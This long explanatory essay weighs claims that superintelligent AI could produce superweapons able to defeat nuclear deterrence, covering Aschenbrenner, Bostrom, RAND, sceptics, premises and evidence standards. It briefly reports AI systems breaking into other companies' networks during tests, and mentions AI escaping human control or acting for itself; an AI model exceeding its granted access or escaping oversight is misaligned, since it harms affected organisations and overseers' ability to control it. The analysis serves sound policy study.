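# Claims that superintelligent AI could produce decisive military superweapons, and how to weigh them

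## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Some analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) expect the first state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, to gain weapons no rival can resist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage", and he thought the advantage would likely be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". This means the leading state could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. The claim is a forecast, since nobody has built such a capability or superintelligence itself.

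Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems will take over AI research and improve very quickly. A government would then put "billions of automated scientists and engineers and technicians" to work on weapons, and military advances that once took a century would arrive in less than a decade. Meanwhile, robots would build factories that make more robots, so the leading state would have greater numbers as well as better designs. He thinks a state whose AI was a couple of years ahead of a rival's would have complete dominance, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved fast.

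He supports the claim about conventional war with a precedent, the 1991 Gulf War. He offers less support for the nuclear claim, citing some conceivable methods, such as better sensors for finding submarines, and one recent case of successful missile defence against a conventional attack. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but sets this aside on the ground that "no godlike advances are necessary".

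### From Bostrom to the Senate

The claim rests on the concept of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a superiority great enough for complete world domination. He argued that whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain this advantage depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, the leading project will probably finish before any other has begun that transition. If the transition takes decades, several projects are likely to complete it at around the same time. In Bostrom's account, domination could come through economics or persuasion as well as military force, and the dominant agent might be the AI itself.

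Aschenbrenner narrowed this to a state with better weapons, and added nuclear forces to what those weapons could defeat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting position the "dominance doctrine" and identifies three assumptions behind it. Once AI does the research, a small lead must grow until rivals cannot catch up. The leader must be able to turn better AI into better weapons, and the operators must keep control of a system much cleverer than they are. Critics can reject Aschenbrenner's conclusion for opposite reasons. Supporters of what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine" agree about the power of superintelligence but expect humans to lose control of it, while supporters of the "replacement doctrine" think AI will take over much human work without ever letting one actor prevail over all the others.

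In March 2025, better-known figures took up the idea. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the strategy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses "superweapons", meaning capabilities that would by themselves give their holder a decisive advantage, and separates two levels. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. The distinction matters because good evidence for a crippling cyberweapon is not evidence that anyone could disarm a nuclear power. The paper often hedges with "may" and "could", but it also compares a sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.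 The same comparison appears in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point.

A much weaker form of the claim reached Congress within a year of the Aschenbrenner essay that made it famous. On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy, testified to a Senate armed services subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) said that advanced AI "might" bring the sudden emergence of "a decisive wonder weapon", RAND's phrase for a superweapon. His example, much smaller than Aschenbrenner's, was a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. As he described it, the strike would not prevent nuclear retaliation. Mitre also said the history of military innovation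 suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it first, which counts against the assumption that the first builder wins. He still urged the government, in the video RAND issued with the testimony, to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon".

### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Mitre was speaking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Mitre's definition includes both "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence", while OpenAI's charter, quoted in a Lawfare article on AGI and deterrence, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive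 tasks". Amadori and colleagues record a stronger usage, in which the AI surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

The difference matters for weapons because AGI would give a state more engineers, perhaps very many more, while Aschenbrenner's argument rests on engineers who are each much smarter than any human alive. Evidence about AGI alone doesn't show what those engineers could do.

In September 2026 official American usage departed from all of these definitions. President Trump suggested a new name for AI on 22 September, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order keeps the existing legal definition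 of AI and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft another. The existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which includes spam filters. By early December some departments were using both terms, sometimes on the same web page, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In federal documents written after September 2026, "Super Intelligence" may therefore refer to ordinary software, so the term is not evidence that a military breakthrough is near.

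### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if the state could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. A disarming first strike destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear force that retaliation would be impossible or tolerable to the attacker.

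Nuclear powers protect their second strike by basing weapons in ways that fail differently:

- **Silos** are reinforced underground shafts. An enemy knows where they are, but has to hit each one accurately, and the missiles inside can leave within minutes.
- **Mobile launchers** carry missiles on heavy vehicles and survive by moving and hiding.
- **Submarines** on patrol hide in the ocean. They are the hardest to find, and in the judgement of Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) the laws of physics still keep the seas far from transparent.
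- **Bombers** are easy targets on a runway, but their crews can take off on warning, and commanders can call them back.

Russia and China use all four. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, and Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker facing a mixed force has to defeat every part at nearly the same time, because whatever survives can be used to retaliate. The attacker also has to avoid detection, because a state may launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the attack lands.

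All this limits what a richer or better-armed state can demand. Suppose such a state orders a nuclear-armed neighbour to give up its government. The stronger state might win every battle and still lose its largest cities, so the demand is not worth making. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that deterrence restrains even a state with a large technological lead when it tries to impose its political will on weaker rivals. He added that deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". A stronger state can still apply sanctions, or press hard on issues too minor for a threat of nuclear retaliation to be believable.

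There are three ways to undo a second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before launch, cut the command links through which leaders order a launch, or intercept the missiles in flight. An attacker may also combine them, and a little arithmetic shows what that buys. Take a rival with *N* warheads. Let *d* be the share the attacker destroys, *c* the share of the remainder that never receives an order, and *i* the share of launched warheads that the defence stops. The number that arrives is, on average,

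*N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *i*).

With 400 warheads and a success rate of 70 per cent at each stage, about 11 warheads get through. At 90 per cent the average falls to 0.4, which still leaves roughly one chance in three that at least one lands. Because the stages combine, no single method has to be perfect. But the formula treats the stages, and the fate of each warhead, as independent. A victim that notices its command links failing may disperse its launchers or fire early, which lowers *d* just when the attacker is relying on it. A flaw in the attacker's planning could also undermine all three stages at once.

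### The doubters

Most of the prominent sceptics accept that AI may transform warfare, but dispute that this would lead to a usable victory over a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI could spread weapons of mass destruction to more hands but will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, in which each side can devastate the other. The political scientist Alex Weisiger, in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, grants that a wonder weapon would bring a significant advantage, but argues that the old limits on turning military force into political results would remain. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the subject together for *Foreign Affairs*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that even a first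 strike that was 95 per cent effective would be a massive gamble. Such a strike would leave 20 of the 400 warheads mentioned above.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani do think very fast AI progress could create "windows of vulnerability" before a rival has time to adapt. That possibility is the strongest reason not to dismiss Aschenbrenner's claim outright, and it makes the speed of development as important as the physics.

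### Why the judgement matters now

People draw incompatible policies from the same claim. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win the race, and that an arms-control treaty would be unstable because a signatory could break out of it too easily. Hendrycks and his co-authors start from much the same fear but conclude that states should expect rivals to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose racing. They argue that if superintelligence really would be militarily decisive, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers and the risk that the winner loses control of its own AI. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI and outlaw superintelligence, though his stated aim of controlling an "exploding and dangerous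 technology" is broader than weapons.

A government that wrongly believes the claim may accept the dangers of a race, or attack a rival's data centres, for an advantage that does not exist, while one that wrongly dismisses it could lose its deterrent. Belief can also do harm whether or not the weapon works, and Mitre warned the Senate that perceptions of feasibility could become as critical as the technology. There are already signs of this. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. A state with that worry has reason to build more warheads or keep its forces ready to launch faster.

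Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive have also moved earlier. In November 2026 the research group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence, will exist before 2028. Cotra reached a similar date in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by what she called a naive extrapolation. By 19 November the trade publication Defense One was covering the prospect for military readers, in Croxton's *'I was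 seriously wrong'* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but objected to treating it as the baseline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, wrote that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect slower progress think the bottleneck comes later, in gathering data from fields outside AI. Weapons development looks like one of those fields, since engineers have to build and test the hardware. Even if the shortest forecasts are right, they predict only when superintelligence will arrive, and in Aschenbrenner's main scenario it takes a matter of years after that for older militaries to be outclassed.

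## Writing the claim down so that it can be checked

People on both sides of the dispute complain that nobody has said exactly what the leading state's advantage would be. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect superintelligence to be powerful enough to end humanity, but they list "What does this decisive strategic advantage look like?" among their open research questions. Winter-Levy, who thinks nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, told 80,000 Hours that the concept is "underspecified" and conflates different things. The first step is therefore to state the claim precisely enough that a believer and a doubter could agree on what would prove one of them wrong.

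### Seven things to fix

An analyst has to specify who holds the AI, whom they would use it against, what effect it would have, what counts as decisive, how large a lead the holder has, the date by which this would happen, and how sure the holder must be before acting.

Whether a weapon is decisive depends partly on who holds it, because some actors can bear much heavier losses than others. In the comments on an online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader points out that an AI acting for itself might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its side, since it could restore itself from surviving copies. The essay's author replies that a democratic United States would not attack China unless it was almost certain of avoiding catastrophic retaliation.

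Naming the target country matters as much, because some nuclear powers would be harder to overcome than others. The same essay answers "Probably not" to whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the essay suggests that economic decline might undo it without a military defeat. Smaller nuclear powers look easiest to disarm.

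"Undermining deterrence" can mean that a state can no longer retaliate, or only that it fears it might soon be unable to. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the mere impression that an adversary can locate a state's weapons would be enough to unsettle deterrence. That may well be true, but it is a claim about fear, and evidence for it doesn't show that anyone can carry out a disarming strike.

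Nuclear strategists disagree about what would count as decisive. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's warheads would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could devastate the United States. He said that supporters of "damage limitation", long US government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. He regards the choice between these views as political, so no engineering result can settle it. An analyst who calls a weapon decisive therefore has to state how many warheads may get through.

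The analyst should specify what a lead is measured in as well as its size. *Situational Awareness* describes AI leads ranging from "mere months" to "a year or two or three", and compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when Aschenbrenner thinks American weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He forecasts more than ten years of military progress per calendar year. At that pace, a two-year lead would equal at least twenty years of progress, about the Gulf War gap, while a two-month lead would equal about two. But the American-led coalition already had its better weapons in the field, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in designs. The analyst should therefore also say how far ahead the holder is in weapons that crews can use.

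A forecast needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. Few people who take the threat seriously give one, but Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. The claim should also state how long the advantage would last. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) write in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that states race because they expect a first-mover advantage that is both overwhelming and "enduring". A weapon that works for six months before the rival adapts would be overwhelming but not enduring.

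People making these claims most often leave out how sure the weapon's holder must be that it would work. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Would he believe it and launch hundreds of warheads, when nobody can rehearse the attack? A leader's confidence in a strike is separate from the probability that it would succeed. Leaders won't order a strike they don't trust, even if it would work, and a leader who trusts one that would fail will start a nuclear war.

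### One sentence about submarines

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that improved sensor networks and analysis "could locate even the quietest current nuclear submarines". A vague version of this claim, that better sensors could find submarines, can't be refuted, because "could" allows for any number of failures. In a sense, the vague version also came true long ago. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, as Winter-Levy noted, but it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

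The version of the sentence below specifies all seven things. The numbers are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

| To fix | In Aschenbrenner's sentence | A version one could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the AI | Not stated | The United States, with superintelligence under its control |
| Against whom | Any state with nuclear submarines | Russia |
| What effect | "locate" | Tracks every Russian missile submarine on patrol closely enough to attack it, for 30 days without a break, while Russia uses decoys and jamming |
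| What counts as decisive | Not stated | No submarine on patrol manages to launch |
| How large a lead | Not stated; "a couple years" in the next paragraph | Two years in AI, with the sensors and weapons already in service |
| By when | Not stated | The end of 2035 |
| How sure | Not stated | 95 per cent, in the judgement of a team that did not build the system |

The specified version is far more demanding. If ten submarines are on patrol and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all ten is only about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of stopping all ten, it would need about a 99.5 per cent chance against each. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so one escape would matter a great deal.

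The claim can also be refuted. The United States could test the network against its own quiet submarines, and if they repeatedly escaped, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The claim would fail if physicists showed that the signal at patrol depth is too faint for any sensor the country could afford to deploy widely, or if 2035 passed without such a network. Writing the claim down also makes it easier to see which part of it a piece of evidence supports. Pimpale cites research in which satellite radar detected the wakes of moving submarines in certain conditions. This supports detection but not continuous tracking, which he says would require underwater drones.

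### Sorting the proposed weapons by what they must achieve

Even the full submarine claim covers only one part of a nuclear force, and many proposed superweapons would not affect nuclear forces at all. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. Their examples of the first, subnuclear dominance, are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure, "exotic" devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. The second level requires weapons that would defeat nuclear deterrence, such as a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation. They add a "fog of war machine" that would generate deceptions so elaborate that a rival no longer knows what is happening.

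The sorting works only if the analyst classifies weapons by their effect rather than their hardware. A cyberweapon that shuts down a power grid is subnuclear, but one that stops launch orders from reaching submarines would attack deterrence. The "splendid first cyber strike" in Mitre's testimony belongs with the subnuclear weapons. The fog of war machine is harder to classify. Lalwani, drawing on work by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, pointed out that AI could also improve military deception enough to offset an opponent's better surveillance, in which case the same tool would help a state hide its missiles.

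*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a route that fits neither level. The leading state could press for a series of small concessions, none of them worth a nuclear war, while using AI persuasion to convince the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. The rival would lose even though it kept its nuclear weapons. The paper also describes the plan's weakness, which is that nobody can predict which demand will go too far.

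Hendrycks and his co-authors end their list with "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can foresee today. Much of the argument in *Situational Awareness* depends on such weapons, and Aschenbrenner calls "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine" more important than hacking or drone swarms. His one nuclear example, "remotely deactivating all the nukes", gives a result but no method for producing it. Without a design, nobody can check whether such a weapon is physically possible or estimate its price.

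In the Perry World House volume, Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. To the claim that AI could hack a nuclear command system, he replies that the owner could disconnect the system from outside networks. He has no answer if AI could then brainwash the officers who run it, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems by then. Someone who may assume any capability that physics allows will always win such an exchange, but winning does not help a government decide what to do.

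Even a weapon nobody has imagined would have limits. Fearon argues that it will obey the laws of physics. He also argues that no AI can anticipate an attack route that a general picks by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order goes out, or exactly predict events that depend on vast amounts of information nobody has. Like the known candidates, the weapon would have to stop nearly every warhead, and someone would have to build it and trust it.

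None of this makes the chance zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. A sensible forecaster gives the whole group a single probability and doesn't raise it each time someone thinks of another device.

### The argument, premise by premise

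Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. It must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, and it must be able to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. They require a leap because if capability grew gradually, rivals could keep up by running their own projects, or see where things were heading and intervene. They assume both conditions in their case against racing and don't argue that either is true, so the paper is not evidence that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage.

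Spelled out in full, the argument needs seven premises:

1. Superintelligence arrives, and the state that builds it can control it.
2. That state leads its rivals by enough.
3. The AI greatly speeds up weapons research.
4. The new weapons work.
5. The state builds them in quantity.
6. The rival fails to respond in time.
7. The state can put the result to political use.

Few writers on either side dispute that superintelligence may arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that estimates have since moved much earlier. Writers disagree more about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Barnett and Scher think such systems will probably have goals of their own, and that a plan to use them for national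 advantage may therefore be flawed from the start.

Aschenbrenner accepts the premise about the lead only if American laboratories tighten their security very soon. Otherwise, he writes in *Situational Awareness*, China will steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities. This is awkward for believers, because he is their best-known advocate and he expects the lead to vanish under the policies in force when he wrote. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any security would be good enough, and point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

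Pimpale's argument assumes less about weapons research than Aschenbrenner's. It requires AI to take over most of the intellectual labour in aerospace engineering, but it doesn't require progress in robotics. Fearon accepts that AI may produce brilliant ideas for weapons but thinks factories and armed forces will adopt them slowly, because adoption takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

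Whether the weapons would work is the sharpest disagreement. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do:

- prevent launch on warning
- destroy the submarines
- destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the silos
- intercept whatever survives
- overcome the "nuclear taboo", the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

He believes the first five have so far been too expensive, not physically impossible, and that more accurate, lower-yield warheads could weaken the taboo by killing far fewer people. Fearon replies in the Perry World House volume that a disarming strike requires a sequence of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test in advance. His case is strong against a strike alone and against a near-perfect missile defence alone, but he considers them separately. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also gives a strike alone little chance, but finds it plausible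 that a strike and a defence could succeed together.

Building in quantity makes it harder to catch the rival unprepared, because millions of ocean sensors or a shield of interceptors would be visible for years before they were ready. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a sudden improvement in how AI analyses intelligence a state already collects might stay invisible. The version of the claim in which the rival gets the least warning is therefore that better analysis of existing data reveals where its weapons are. But the attacker would then have no new shield against any weapons the analysis missed.

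How fast a rival could respond depends on the response. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives reasons to worry that some responses would be slow. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Lalwani's examples of countermeasures for mobile launchers, such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles, are much quicker. If the leading state had a two-year lead, a rival could put up netting in that time but could not build a new class of submarine.

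The last premise is political. Pimpale thinks a state able to strike first without retaliation could credibly threaten to win almost any war. Fearon and Winter-Levy doubt that military superiority makes other states obey so easily, and Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons.

A critic needs to refute only one of the seven premises, but the premises are not independent. A longer lead makes almost all the later ones easier to satisfy, so multiplying separate estimates for each premise would not give a sound probability for the whole claim.

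### Where the reasoning tends to slip

The most common fault is moving from "could" to "will". *Situational Awareness* says that sensors "could locate" submarines, small drones "could infiltrate" enemy territory and better targeting "could dramatically improve missile defense". The next paragraph begins, "It would simply be no contest", with no argument in between to show that these three possibilities are certain. Sceptics make the same mistake. Fearon opens his chapter in the Perry World House volume by arguing that AGI is "not likely" to undo the effects of nuclear weapons, and concludes that it "will not".

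Another mistake is to treat a large advantage as decisive. Winter-Levy puts the combined economy of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still cannot make North Korea give way on matters it cares about. Even if Aschenbrenner is right that the leader's economy would "trounce" its rivals' within a decade, the leader might still be unable to disarm any of them.

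The most serious slide is from claiming that AI could beat a weak army to claiming that it could disarm a nuclear power, because the second claim requires a higher standard of success. In the Gulf War, by Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. It could absorb those losses, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to inflict worse ones. His other precedent is an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles. The defenders stopped 99 per cent of them, which was a great success against conventional warheads, but the three that got through could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

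## Telling possibility arguments from evidence of capability

A writer who says that AI "could" produce a weapon may mean that the idea contains no contradiction, that physics permits it, or that engineers have already built half of it. The table below lists these degrees of support from weakest to strongest, next to the technology readiness levels (TRLs) that engineers and procurement officials use. TRLs run from 1, when someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, when a system has worked successfully in operation.

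| Level of support | What someone has shown | Nearest TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Not contradictory | The idea makes sense as described | None |
| Allowed by known physics | No law of nature forbids the effect on the scale required | None, or 1 if someone has observed the principle |
| A design exists | Engineers can list the parts, how they fit together and roughly what they cost | 2 |
| Components demonstrated | The critical parts work, in a laboratory or in the field | 3 to 5 |
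| Whole system tested | The assembled system does the job in trials | 6 to 8 |
| Works against an opponent who resists | The system does the job while a capable enemy tries to defeat it | 9, in part |

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are only a rough guide to military capability. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) explains that a system reaches TRL 8 when someone has built it and it has passed its tests, and TRL 9 when it has succeeded on real missions. In checking old forecasts, the two US Army researchers counted a technology as having arrived once it reached TRL 8, because whether a mission ever takes place depends on politics. That standard is reasonable for judging what industry can build, but it is too lenient for a weapon meant to defeat a nuclear deterrent, which the rival designed to survive such an attack. Even TRL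 9 may not be enough, because a system can reach it against a weak enemy that never adapts.

Kott and Perconti also point out that a forecast about a "technology" can refer to a component, a complete system, or what the system lets its user do. Superweapon claims are about what the user can do, but the evidence for them is usually about components. A weapon therefore ranks no higher than its least supported essential part, and that rank applies only to the task for which there is evidence.

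### Six statements from the debate

*Situational Awareness* suggests that superintelligence might allow "remotely deactivating all the nukes." Without a method, this is only a logical possibility.

A scenario from OpenAI belongs at the same level, although it looks more technical. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine a world in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first goes on patrol, sensing science would already be fifty years beyond the point expected at the end of that submarine's life. But they assume the speed-up for illustration and avoid predicting timelines. They also don't describe a sensor, and even after a century of progress, no sensor could detect a signal too faint to separate from the noise of the sea.

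The possibility argument is stronger for the "mouse-sized autonomous drones" in *Situational Awareness*, which would slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. Living mice show that something that size can move, sense its surroundings and find its way, but not that a machine that size could cross a continent, report back unnoticed and disable a missile. Aschenbrenner gives no design for such a machine.

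Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and field the means of destroying almost all of a rival's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines. Nuclear powers already own missiles accurate enough to threaten silos, but the evidence on submarines goes little further than radar detection of their wakes. Nobody has published a design that covers all the targets at once, and Pimpale's own wording implies that the design work is still to come. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the strike as a whole is physically possible.

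AI systems have demonstrated some components of the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described to the Senate. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. Crippling a country's defences in one blow would require far more than breaking into a company.

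Aschenbrenner's example of the 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel is the only one of the six to reach the top level, because the defences worked against a real, though conventional, attack. The same event counts only as a demonstration of components when cited to support a shield against a Russian nuclear attack, since nobody has tested a defence on that scale or against a force with Russia's decoys.

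### A billion automated scientists

Much of the confidence in *Situational Awareness* comes from an argument that doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Aschenbrenner writes that "a billion superintelligent scientists will be able to do a lot". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a similar image, a "country of geniuses in a data center". In January 2026 he warned that such a country may be the most serious national security threat in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. He has also compared AI's effect on policy to the effect of nuclear weapons on geopolitics.

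The strongest form of the argument is that humans have examined only a tiny part of what is physically possible, and that superintelligent researchers would examine far more of it, faster and with fewer mistakes. A decisive weapon, on this view, very probably exists among those possibilities, even if nobody today can name it.

Some arithmetic shows what sheer numbers can do. Suppose each new idea has a one-in-a-million chance of being a decisive weapon. A million independent ideas then give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten million make success almost certain. But this takes for granted that such a weapon exists to be found. Let *q* be the probability that it does, *p* the chance that a single idea works if it does, and *m* the number of ideas. The chance of success is

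*q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ).

Adding researchers moves the second factor towards 1 but does not change *q*. If *q* is 10 per cent, the total cannot exceed 10 per cent, even with a billion scientists.

The argument does establish that if superintelligence arrives, a lack of ideas for defeating a deterrent will not protect it, and that an expert's failure to think of a method today is weak evidence that none exists. A superintelligence may quickly solve problems that need only thought.

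A possibility argument leaves open whether a given problem has a solution. For example, multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected that the true answer was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The AI found a faster method than any human had, but also proved that the even faster one many people expected does not exist. A billion scientists looking for a way to track submarines could likewise improve on existing methods and find that the one they hoped for is impossible.

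The argument also doesn't show that thinking will be enough. Whether a sensor can follow a quiet submarine depends partly on how the ocean behaves at particular depths and seasons, which someone has to measure. Believers can fairly reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments and would get more out of old data, but it would still need some experiments.

"We cannot rule it out" is true of every unknown weapon and defence, including a sensor that finds submarines and a coating that hides them, so it gives a defence ministry no reason to prepare for one before the other. *Situational Awareness* predicts new defences, such as impenetrable missile defence, that would "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria". If that happened, the first state to gain an advantage might not keep it.

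Believers can answer that sceptics have often been wrong in this way. Rutherford dismissed atomic power, and the history of AI offers more examples. Pruet and colleagues recall that in 2006 researchers found it very difficult to train neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, with more than two hidden layers. Six years later a Toronto team trained one with eight, and it clearly outperformed the best image recognition systems of the time. In 2016 the program AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go far earlier than many knowledgeable people had thought possible.

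The list of surprises does show that sceptics' failure to imagine something is not evidence against it. But in the AI cases researchers could see quickly whether they had succeeded. Pruet and colleagues draw much the same lesson, that with enough data and computing power deep learning will solve any challenge where people can measure success. A plan to disarm Russia can be tried only once, and until then everyone has to rely on models of what Russia would do, whereas a Go program can lose a million games while it learns. The list also leaves out searches that found nothing, which people are less keen to write up.

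### What AI could do by late 2026

By then, AI had achieved results in mathematics that make the billion scientists more plausible. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for generations. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. No real fluid does this, so the theorem doesn't help a weapons designer, but it is relevant here because a large team of agents kept up a long search and succeeded. However, a computer could check their proof line by line, which it cannot do for a claim that a sensor will work in the North Atlantic in winter.

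Calculation in physics is closer to weapons work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. It solved 46 without web access. The one problem that no model solved required finding the equation that had produced a given curve. Engineers do a lot of calculation in the usual direction, from equation to result, and AI has made that very cheap.

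Somebody had already chosen the problems, which were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known methods to a new case. They write that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and that in their experience agents are poor at dropping a question that proves too hard and finding a better one. They add that this is not evidence about future AI.

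*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 56 projects that physicists had carried out themselves, giving them the sort of brief a professor gives at the start. The agents had to read the literature, choose a method, get the right numbers and write a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27 per cent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored almost perfectly on set calculations, passed 23 per cent.

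Physicists then read all 168 runs that GPT-6 Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting. The agents rarely failed for lack of physics knowledge. In nearly half of the failed runs, their reasoning was not rigorous enough. A typical fault was circular checking, in which an agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. This fault would be very dangerous in a disarming strike, because there would be no next experiment to expose the mistake, as there would be in a laboratory.

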